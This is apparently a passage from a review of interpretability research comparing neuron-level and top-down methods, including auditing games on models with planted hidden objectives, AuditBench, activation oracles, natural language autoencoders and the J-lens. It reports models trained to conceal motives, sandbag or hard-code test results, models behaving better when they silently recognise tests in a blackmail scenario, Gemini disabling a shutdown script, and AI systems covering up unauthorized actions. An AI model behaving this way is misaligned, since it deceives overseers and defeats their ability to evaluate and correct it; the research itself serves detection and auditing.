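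The first test uses random text as an easy comparison, since few random passages resemble what a given neuron responds to. The second is more demanding because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network needs. Even so, Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each token raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. This result excludes an extra expert that processes every token. When *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that expert, the share of active neurons that the model had to keep rose from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them.

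The same study measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share of neurons fell with size, but the number rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
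| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take more than three days at one second per neuron. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain most of a logit difference in Llama 3.1 8B, because they asked a much narrower question. Explaining the choice between "are" and "is" doesn't require the neurons that make the model write English or predict a verb. The number of neurons in an explanation therefore depends heavily on how much of the model's behaviour it covers.

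Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. This neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, which is a percentage of neuron poles rather than of individual occasions.

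They also addressed two other objections to neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

To interpret a neuron's output, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector from a middle layer into words. It averages the gradients that link that layer to the model's output across many positions in many texts. The October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* reports that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average, and introduces an improved version of the J-lens. Some of the readings behind the 1% figure may therefore be wrong, although Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching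 neurons off.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons selected without labelled examples usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but better than keyword search. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

The new results also come from particular collections of text. The LessWrong user testingthewaters responded to the work by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), recalling that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail in those situations, as the descriptions of BERT's neurons and Chinchilla's heads did when the inputs changed.

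## Tests on models whose hidden behaviour is known

Studies of probes, circuits and neurons usually measure success in different ways, which makes the approaches hard to compare. A fairer test is to train a hidden behaviour into a model and see which methods help an investigator find it. Researchers can try every method on the same model, and because they know what was planted, they can reject explanations that only sound plausible. Bastings and colleagues tested saliency maps this way with planted shortcut words. Newer tests plant motives and train the model to conceal them.

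### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective:

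1. Its training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

An auditor might easily notice the chocolate. To win, they had to find the motive behind all the oddities.

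The game compared black-box access, which means only talking to the model, with white-box access to its internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended crucially on access to the training data. In a later version with AI agents as auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text, so these successes are weak evidence that anyone could read the motive from activations alone.

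Black-box access also failed in a game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who made some models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Auditors who could only talk to the models could not identify which ones were sandbagging.

### AuditBench

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing, one that trains on discreet answers and a stricter one, called KTO, that also penalises confessions.

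The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts per target with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
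| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table uses activations. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with chosen words. The helper writes many varied inputs for a tool and returns all the results to the auditor.

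Five tools, including steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, used activations. Activation oracles answer questions about activations in words. On targets trained on documents and with the milder method of discouraging confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets trained with KTO, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Even on the targets where these tools helped, the best tools that used only outputs did better.

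The helper made a difference of more than 15 points to the same output-only tools, so much of their lead came from the variety of inputs. Their lead therefore doesn't show that outputs contain more information than activations. The sparse autoencoder and the oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger the behaviour. Text completion also suits targets trained on documents, because it can make them reproduce similar text, and it reached 86.6% on the easier of these targets. On targets trained with example conversations and KTO, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

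Individual cases also favour output-only tools. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with prefilling or text completion and a helper. Another target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools that read activations helped the auditor find this, but when the target had to write users' messages, it invented users from Anthropic, and the auditor followed up that clue.

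A tool can also provide good evidence that the auditor fails to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results, sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor still asked generic coding questions. Steering the target models towards honesty made the results worse because their answers often included confessions to faults they didn't have. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the auditor, so a better auditor might change the tools' ranking.

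### Activation oracles

Most tools that read activations return scores or features, which someone then has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead fine-tune a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. After the second layer, a program adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

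*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The scaling gives both vectors equal weight. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the program shortens *v* to (0, 5) and adds it to *h*, which gives (3, 9).

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after those that produced the activations. None of the examples came from models with planted secrets, but Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on such models. One had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. On models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%.

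Output-only methods remained competitive. The best of them was to have the model complete a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat it on two of three kinds of secret. Karvonen and colleagues also found that an oracle could detect invented facts in a model's answer, but so could simple prompting. They warn that oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty.

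### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle to answer questions requires examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models, both of which start as copies of the target:

- **The verbaliser** receives a single activation *h* and writes a description *z* of it.
- **The reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to recover the activation.

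Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error, and the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If the two errors were 0.3 and 1, it would be 0.7. Before reinforcement learning, both models practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

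The training signal doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the practice summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. In the finished versions, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

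Researchers can also use descriptions to intervene on a model. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed an activation vector from each version, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. The result puts the described content on the "causally effective" rung, although the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

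Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the 2025 game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motive only 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. When the auditor could search just the early training text, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not improve its results.

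### Suspecting a test without saying so

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic put it in a simulated company where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one transcript it declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But according to the NLA's description, the situation felt like "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

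To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description indicated awareness of a test. They counted 16% of Opus 4.6's responses in an evaluation of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Anthropic reports less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

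Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should change:

- **Tests and real use:** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never voiced suspicion. Among 50 internal coding conversations, it flagged two, both about designing evaluations.
- **Steering:** They added or subtracted a direction for being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations.
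- **Realism:** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several changes were within the noise.

Together, these checks show that the descriptions track something related to testing, but they are weaker evidence that the model itself had inferred it was being tested. A verbaliser would also pass the first and third checks if it recovered part of the text and made its own judgement about whether the text looked like a test. In the steering check, the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser might only have described what they added. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that a verbaliser has less opportunity to make its own inferences because it receives one activation instead of the whole text.

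The measure can also miss suspicion that the model openly states. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of suspicion than the model's written reasoning did, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark. But the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks often didn't mention a test. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't show how often the model believed it was being tested.

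Training a model to have evaluation awareness could provide a known answer to check explanations against. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a specially trained model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. It presents the two options in both orders because an oracle may be biased towards the last option.

### The J-lens

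The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, gives a list of words instead of a description. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the method. For each layer *l*, the lens is one matrix of averaged gradients:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *t* is the activation's position, *t*′ is the same or a later position, and the average covers a thousand texts. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by *J*ₗ and converts the result into token scores the way the model does after its last layer. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

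Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The J-lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, so the model was using "spider" as an intermediate step.

The workspace paper also applied the J-lens to the blackmail test, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared while the model was still reading the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses that openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's silent recognition of the test probably contributed to its good behaviour. The increase doesn't seem to come only from stopping the model from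 writing "this is a test", which would have influenced the rest of its reasoning, because about 52 of the unedited responses didn't voice suspicion either and none of them ended in blackmail. The model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the edited runs.

For the model from the 2025 game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to count, while an auditor would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

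A second model with a planted behaviour had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared when it began to answer harmless coding requests, but almost never in an unmodified model. They were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents, and aren't proof that the model intended to deceive.

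The J-lens has an important advantage over a verbaliser: it has no knowledge of its own from which to make up an explanation. But it can directly name only concepts that fit in one token, and a list of words doesn't show how they relate. For example, "fake" might refer to the user's email, the whole situation or the model's own answer. Some lists make no sense. The workspace paper cautions that well-practised behaviour, including misbehaviour, might bypass the representations that the J-lens reads.

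### Reading or inventing

Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself. This concern also applies to a model that describes activations, which is far more powerful than a probe and already contains a great deal of knowledge about the world. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether two earlier describing methods reveal anything that isn't available from the input text. The methods were Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, and LIT, a trained method that activation oracles build on.

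The first test used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% correctly from the activations, and the same model answered 64% correctly from the text alone. Another model could reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction matched LIT's on most tasks. A method that describes activations can therefore do well on these questions without revealing anything about how the target model works.

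Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up attributes, so that the text alone couldn't supply the answers:

| Which model had learned about the people? | Faithful result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | Correct answers | 0% for both methods |
| Only the describing model | 0% | 12% to 45% for LIT, 24% to 50% for Patchscopes |

In the second case, the target didn't know the facts, so the describing model must have recalled or guessed them rather than read them from the activations. Lucky guesses are fairly common because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

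Oracles do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues built their own set of invented people and taught only the target model about them. Their oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Most of the answers were still wrong, but the oracles hadn't learned about these people, so the improvement is evidence that they extracted some information from the activations.

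The NLA result from the auditing game is more doubtful. The NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its weights already contained information about the fictitious study. An auditor could win by quoting a description that named the study, even if that information came from the verbaliser's own training rather than the activations. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models, and earlier work had found no features for reward-model bias there either, which suggests that the activations did matter. A more direct check would be to give the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether its descriptions still mention the study.

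NLAs invent some things. For example, descriptions of a rhyme about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. They could only check claims about the input text, so claims about what a model believes or intends may be either more or less reliable.

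Questions suggest answers, which can make it harder to spot when an oracle has invented one. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments with oracles, rewording a question could change scores by about ten percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. Oracles can also miss particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes in fine-tuned oracles, so an oracle's failure to mention something doesn't show that it is absent.

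Viswanath reports in a forum comment that an NLA could name concepts added to a model's activations, with no false positives in four control conditions. Added concepts may be easier to read than ones that arise during ordinary processing.

### Planted and natural behaviour

Deliberately training a behaviour into a model can make it unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on one narrow topic leaves clear traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, but acknowledge that their models still changed in far fewer ways than a commercial model does during training.

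The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how hard it is to find. On AuditBench, with the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which method best represents future models. A tool's score on planted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to how often it would find behaviours that training produced by accident.

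The model that cheated on programming tasks is closer to the natural case. Its developers gave it documents about cheating and rewarded it on real coding tasks, but they did not directly train the broader misbehaviour that followed. Later safety training made it behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour persisted in longer coding tasks. However, the documents had influenced the model in a way that ordinary training might not.

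Occasionally, researchers can discover the cause of a natural behaviour afterwards. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found questions that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. The NLA had led to an explanation that the researchers could confirm without it. But a single success doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other natural behaviours the tool has missed.

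## The case for starting at the top, at the bottom, or at both

Auditing experiments can show which tool works best on a particular set of models, but the tools' rankings change with the target and the auditor. Researchers deciding where to spend years of work therefore also rely on general arguments about what kind of thing a neural network is and how other sciences explained complicated systems.

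### Complexity and emergence

The main argument for top-down work is that a large network is a complex system, with a huge number of parts and many weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems can have emergent properties, which appear only when enough parts interact. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. They conclude that interpretability should likewise begin with high-level characteristics.

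Zou and colleagues frame the choice with two views from neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from connections between neurons in circuits. On the Hopfieldian view, it results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons, which researchers can study without the lower-level details. They think the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. They also cite "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist P. W. Anderson, to support choosing units that suit the phenomenon and looking for rules that hold for those units.

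This argument makes it plausible that useful high-level rules exist, but it doesn't identify the right high-level units. Temperature and pressure are good summaries of air partly because its molecules are nearly interchangeable. Neurons have different learned weights, so a summary of their joint activity can easily leave out something important. The argument also doesn't rule out bottom-up work that moves on to larger units, as when Wang and colleagues grouped attention heads into classes that together carry out a simple algorithm.

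### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte. Explaining the model that briefly would mean compressing it by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

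This is a good argument against expecting a short text to replace a model, but an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to do that. Arora and colleagues traced most of a preference for "are" over "is" to about 200 neurons. Describing each neuron in ten words would take 2,000 words, which is still easy to read. The description can be that short because it relies on the rest of the network without explaining it. Some of a model's size may also come from stored facts, and an explanation of how the model uses them wouldn't have to list them all.

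Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression loses edge cases, unusual situations that no simple rule covers and where risks often arise. Lieberum and colleagues' pseudocode for Chinchilla did become less accurate when the answer labels changed. But top-down methods compress even more. A steering vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up about eight kilobytes. Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that in several datasets such vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The loss of edge cases is a reason to test any short explanation on unusual inputs, whichever approach produced it.

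### Networks that survive losing layers

Zou and colleagues doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. They cite Veit and colleagues (2016), who found that ResNet image classifiers are surprisingly robust to the removal of entire layers. Later studies reported similar robustness in language models. Zou and colleagues consider these findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account, and think the layers gradually refine a shared representation. Hendrycks and Hiscott take the same robustness to indicate that the organisation of the components matters far more than any component in isolation.

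Some of this robustness follows from the network's design. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so removing a layer takes one term out of a sum. Suppose four layers add 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", for a total of 3. If the layers don't affect one another, removing any one of them leaves a difference of at least 1, so "are" still has the higher logit. Each layer could nevertheless have a specific function that a circuit diagram would describe correctly.

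Components can also replace one another. Wang and colleagues discovered this by studying a circuit in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over when the name mover heads were removed. Such findings are evidence against circuits in which every part is necessary, but not against circuits with spare parts.

Robustness makes bottom-up research harder, because removing a part can have less effect than the part normally has. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a network. Robustness also complicates the top-down case, because a model that behaves mostly the same after losing a layer may still have changed in the edge cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider essential for safety.

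### The track record

According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. Their examples are saliency maps, the misleading themes in BERT's neurons, the partial circuit in Chinchilla, sparse autoencoders and feature visualisation, which creates images that strongly activate a neuron. Many of these images are too strange to match to a human concept. They think such research should receive fewer resources, though not stop entirely, and that safety plans should assume it will fail.

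Some of these examples, such as saliency maps under Liu and colleagues' definition, count at least as much against top-down research as against bottom-up research. In the BERT study, annotators found themes for random directions about as often as for neurons, and top-down research usually studies directions. Sparse autoencoders are better evidence against bottom-up research, because linear probes beat them at detecting harmful requests. But probes have also failed, including on lies that models had learned in fine-tuning. A fair comparison would count both approaches' failures on the same tasks.

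Past failures are also a poor reason to dismiss a method when better tools or labels could remove their cause. Linear probes seemed unable to recover Othello-GPT's board state until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels. Bottom-up research may have had a similar problem, since Cammarata attributes some of the apparent incoherence of neurons to weak tools.

Hendrycks and Hiscott credit representation engineering with making models more honest, more resistant to attacks and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. These are successes at controlling models, which doesn't require explaining them. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this, and propose that developers set safety objectives, then use the model's representations to measure whether it meets them and to engineer it so that it does. This is reasonable where the measurements are reliable. But preventative steering with a vector for hallucination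 also changed how often models complied with harmful requests, so a representation can affect more than the property it is named for.

### Starting without a theory

Chris Olah, who leads much of the bottom-up tradition, described its aim in 2023 as studying models "without a priori theories". Vilas and colleagues present this as a response to a weakness of top-down research, which is that someone who looks for a concept may find a pattern that fits it even though the model uses something else. Probes for truth have repeatedly had this problem. Researchers who start with the network's parts may notice distinctions they wouldn't have thought to look for.

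But Vilas and colleagues argue that bottom-up research has assumptions of its own. Researchers choose which parts to study, at what level of detail, under which conditions and in relation to which behaviours, and then interpret what they see. Automated methods have these choices built in. The assumptions behind them are harder to test when they are left unstated. For example, many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying directions because they believed that networks pack many features into few neurons, and some have now returned to neurons.

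To support the case for studying neurons directly, Cammarata trained improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those in larger versions distinguished many kinds of car. The neurons didn't combine unrelated concepts to save space.

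If language models are similar, one obstacle to bottom-up research is much smaller than most researchers believed. The complexity argument would be weaker but would still have some force, because a person can understand each of 100,000 neurons and still not know how their combined activity produces an answer.

Another argument for bottom-up work is that knowing a model's mechanism lets researchers predict its behaviour in new conditions. For example, if they know that a model copies the number of the first noun, they can predict that it will get "the toys that the boy" wrong. They couldn't predict this just from a probe that finds grammatical number in the activations. Knowing the procedure does help, but a high-level account can sometimes be enough.

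*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of starting at the top. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it received a warning that requesting the next problem would lead to a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown had confused it. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had found and tested an explanation without studying the model's neurons, although they depended on the written reasoning being informative.

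The most prominent promise for bottom-up work came in an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called for more mechanistic interpretability and was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which brain areas are active and can't trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison suits top-down research better. They are right about the comparison, but it doesn't show what bottom-up research can achieve. Amodei's forecast also extends to between 2030 and 2035, so disappointing results up to 2025 can't refute it.

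### Levels that constrain each other

Vilas and colleagues recommend working in both directions, based on the history of cognitive neuroscience. Projects to map the brain's connections in fine detail, such as the Human Connectome Project, were supposed to lead to explanations of cognitive abilities. They cite the verdict that these projects "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one function, and partly because researchers can't search such a large space without assumptions about what to look for. But purely top-down programmes also made exaggerated promises.

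Vilas and colleagues report more progress where findings at one level narrowed the possibilities at another. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they understood the circuits' functions better only after working out which computational steps speech might require. Theories of speech recognition also included a step that divides sound into segments, and researchers learned more about how the brain does this by studying the rhythms of large groups of neurons than by studying the connections between individual ones.

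For language models, Vilas and colleagues illustrate the approach with factual recall. They work through four levels:

1. **The task:** Given a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", produce the missing attribute, "Paris".
2. **The algorithm:** Raise the scores of attributes linked to the subject, to the relation and to the two together, add the scores, and choose the highest.
3. **The basic operation:** Use a key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern and its value supplies the associated information.
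4. **The implementation:** Find the parts of the network that act as keys and values, for which feed-forward blocks are good candidates.

With invented scores, the algorithm might work like this:

| Candidate | From "France" | From "capital" | From both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| French | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

This proposal predicts that some vectors in a feed-forward block's first matrix respond strongly to "France", and that the matching vectors in the second matrix raise the scores of things associated with France. If researchers don't find such vectors, they have to revise the proposed implementation or the algorithm. The network's design also limits which algorithms are possible. For example, an algorithm that needs a thousand sequential steps can't run in a single pass through a model with 32 layers.

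Vilas and colleagues want such predictions to face severe tests, ones that a wrong explanation would probably fail. Researchers should ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent, and check the method on systems whose design they already know. They should also compare the proposed mechanism with an untrained model and with other mechanisms that predict the same results. These requirements apply equally to reading vectors and circuits.

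The parallel with the brain is limited because researchers can record every activation in a language model, repeat a run exactly and change one weight at a time. A bottom-up approach that failed on brains might therefore succeed on networks. The advice to combine levels also leaves open how a laboratory should divide its staff. But several of the most informative studies already combine levels, including Arora and colleagues' work on verb agreement. Vilas and colleagues accept studies that cover fewer than all four levels, and they consider "mechanistic sketches" with gaps useful as long as researchers work towards filling them.

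### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons:

- The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and that of others.
- Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting as agents and writing long chains of thought.
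- Models had started to show behaviours worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how developers reward them.

The change came largely from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it couldn't say how low the error had to be or what a given reduction would make possible. It learned more by trying them on tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. The team therefore recommends that researchers choose a "proxy task", which gives measurable feedback and stands in for a problem they expect with future models. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, reading the written reasoning, probing and steering, and developing more complex ones only when these fail.

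In the main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and its measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. But steering can have side effects, and the DeepMind team acknowledges that a core difficulty in such work is showing that reduced awareness caused the change in behaviour.

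Steering and probing are standard top-down tools, so the change partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. One commenter on the post, who linked to their article, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". But the team chose these tools because they worked on particular tasks, and it would accept a complex bottom-up method that did better. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and still describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Nanda, who leads the team, seems more pessimistic about the largest goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

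Another commenter objected that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would discourage important science. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and might have abandoned them if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It thinks too many already do, because such work is appealing and it's easy to spend months on an idea that produces nothing useful. It therefore suggests setting a time limit, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can test the result.

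Proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss strategic deception. A good score shows progress only if the task resembles the problem researchers care about, which is hard to check for future models.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey explains that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that models don't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, but focuses on how models think and generalise at several levels of abstraction, which is close to what Vilas and colleagues recommend.

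Recent incidents are one reason for the change. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. A complete description of the network would help, but they need answers long before one is likely to exist.

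*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Lindsey's team as somewhat more exploratory than the other team. Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or behaviour, tries many tools until it understands what is going on, and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check.

These decisions are good evidence that researchers with access to leading models found complete reverse-engineering too slow for their needs, but weaker evidence that it's impossible. The DeepMind team sees a substantial chance that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years, so a 20-year project could be sound science and still be a bad choice for them. They add that they would want frequent feedback even if they had more time.

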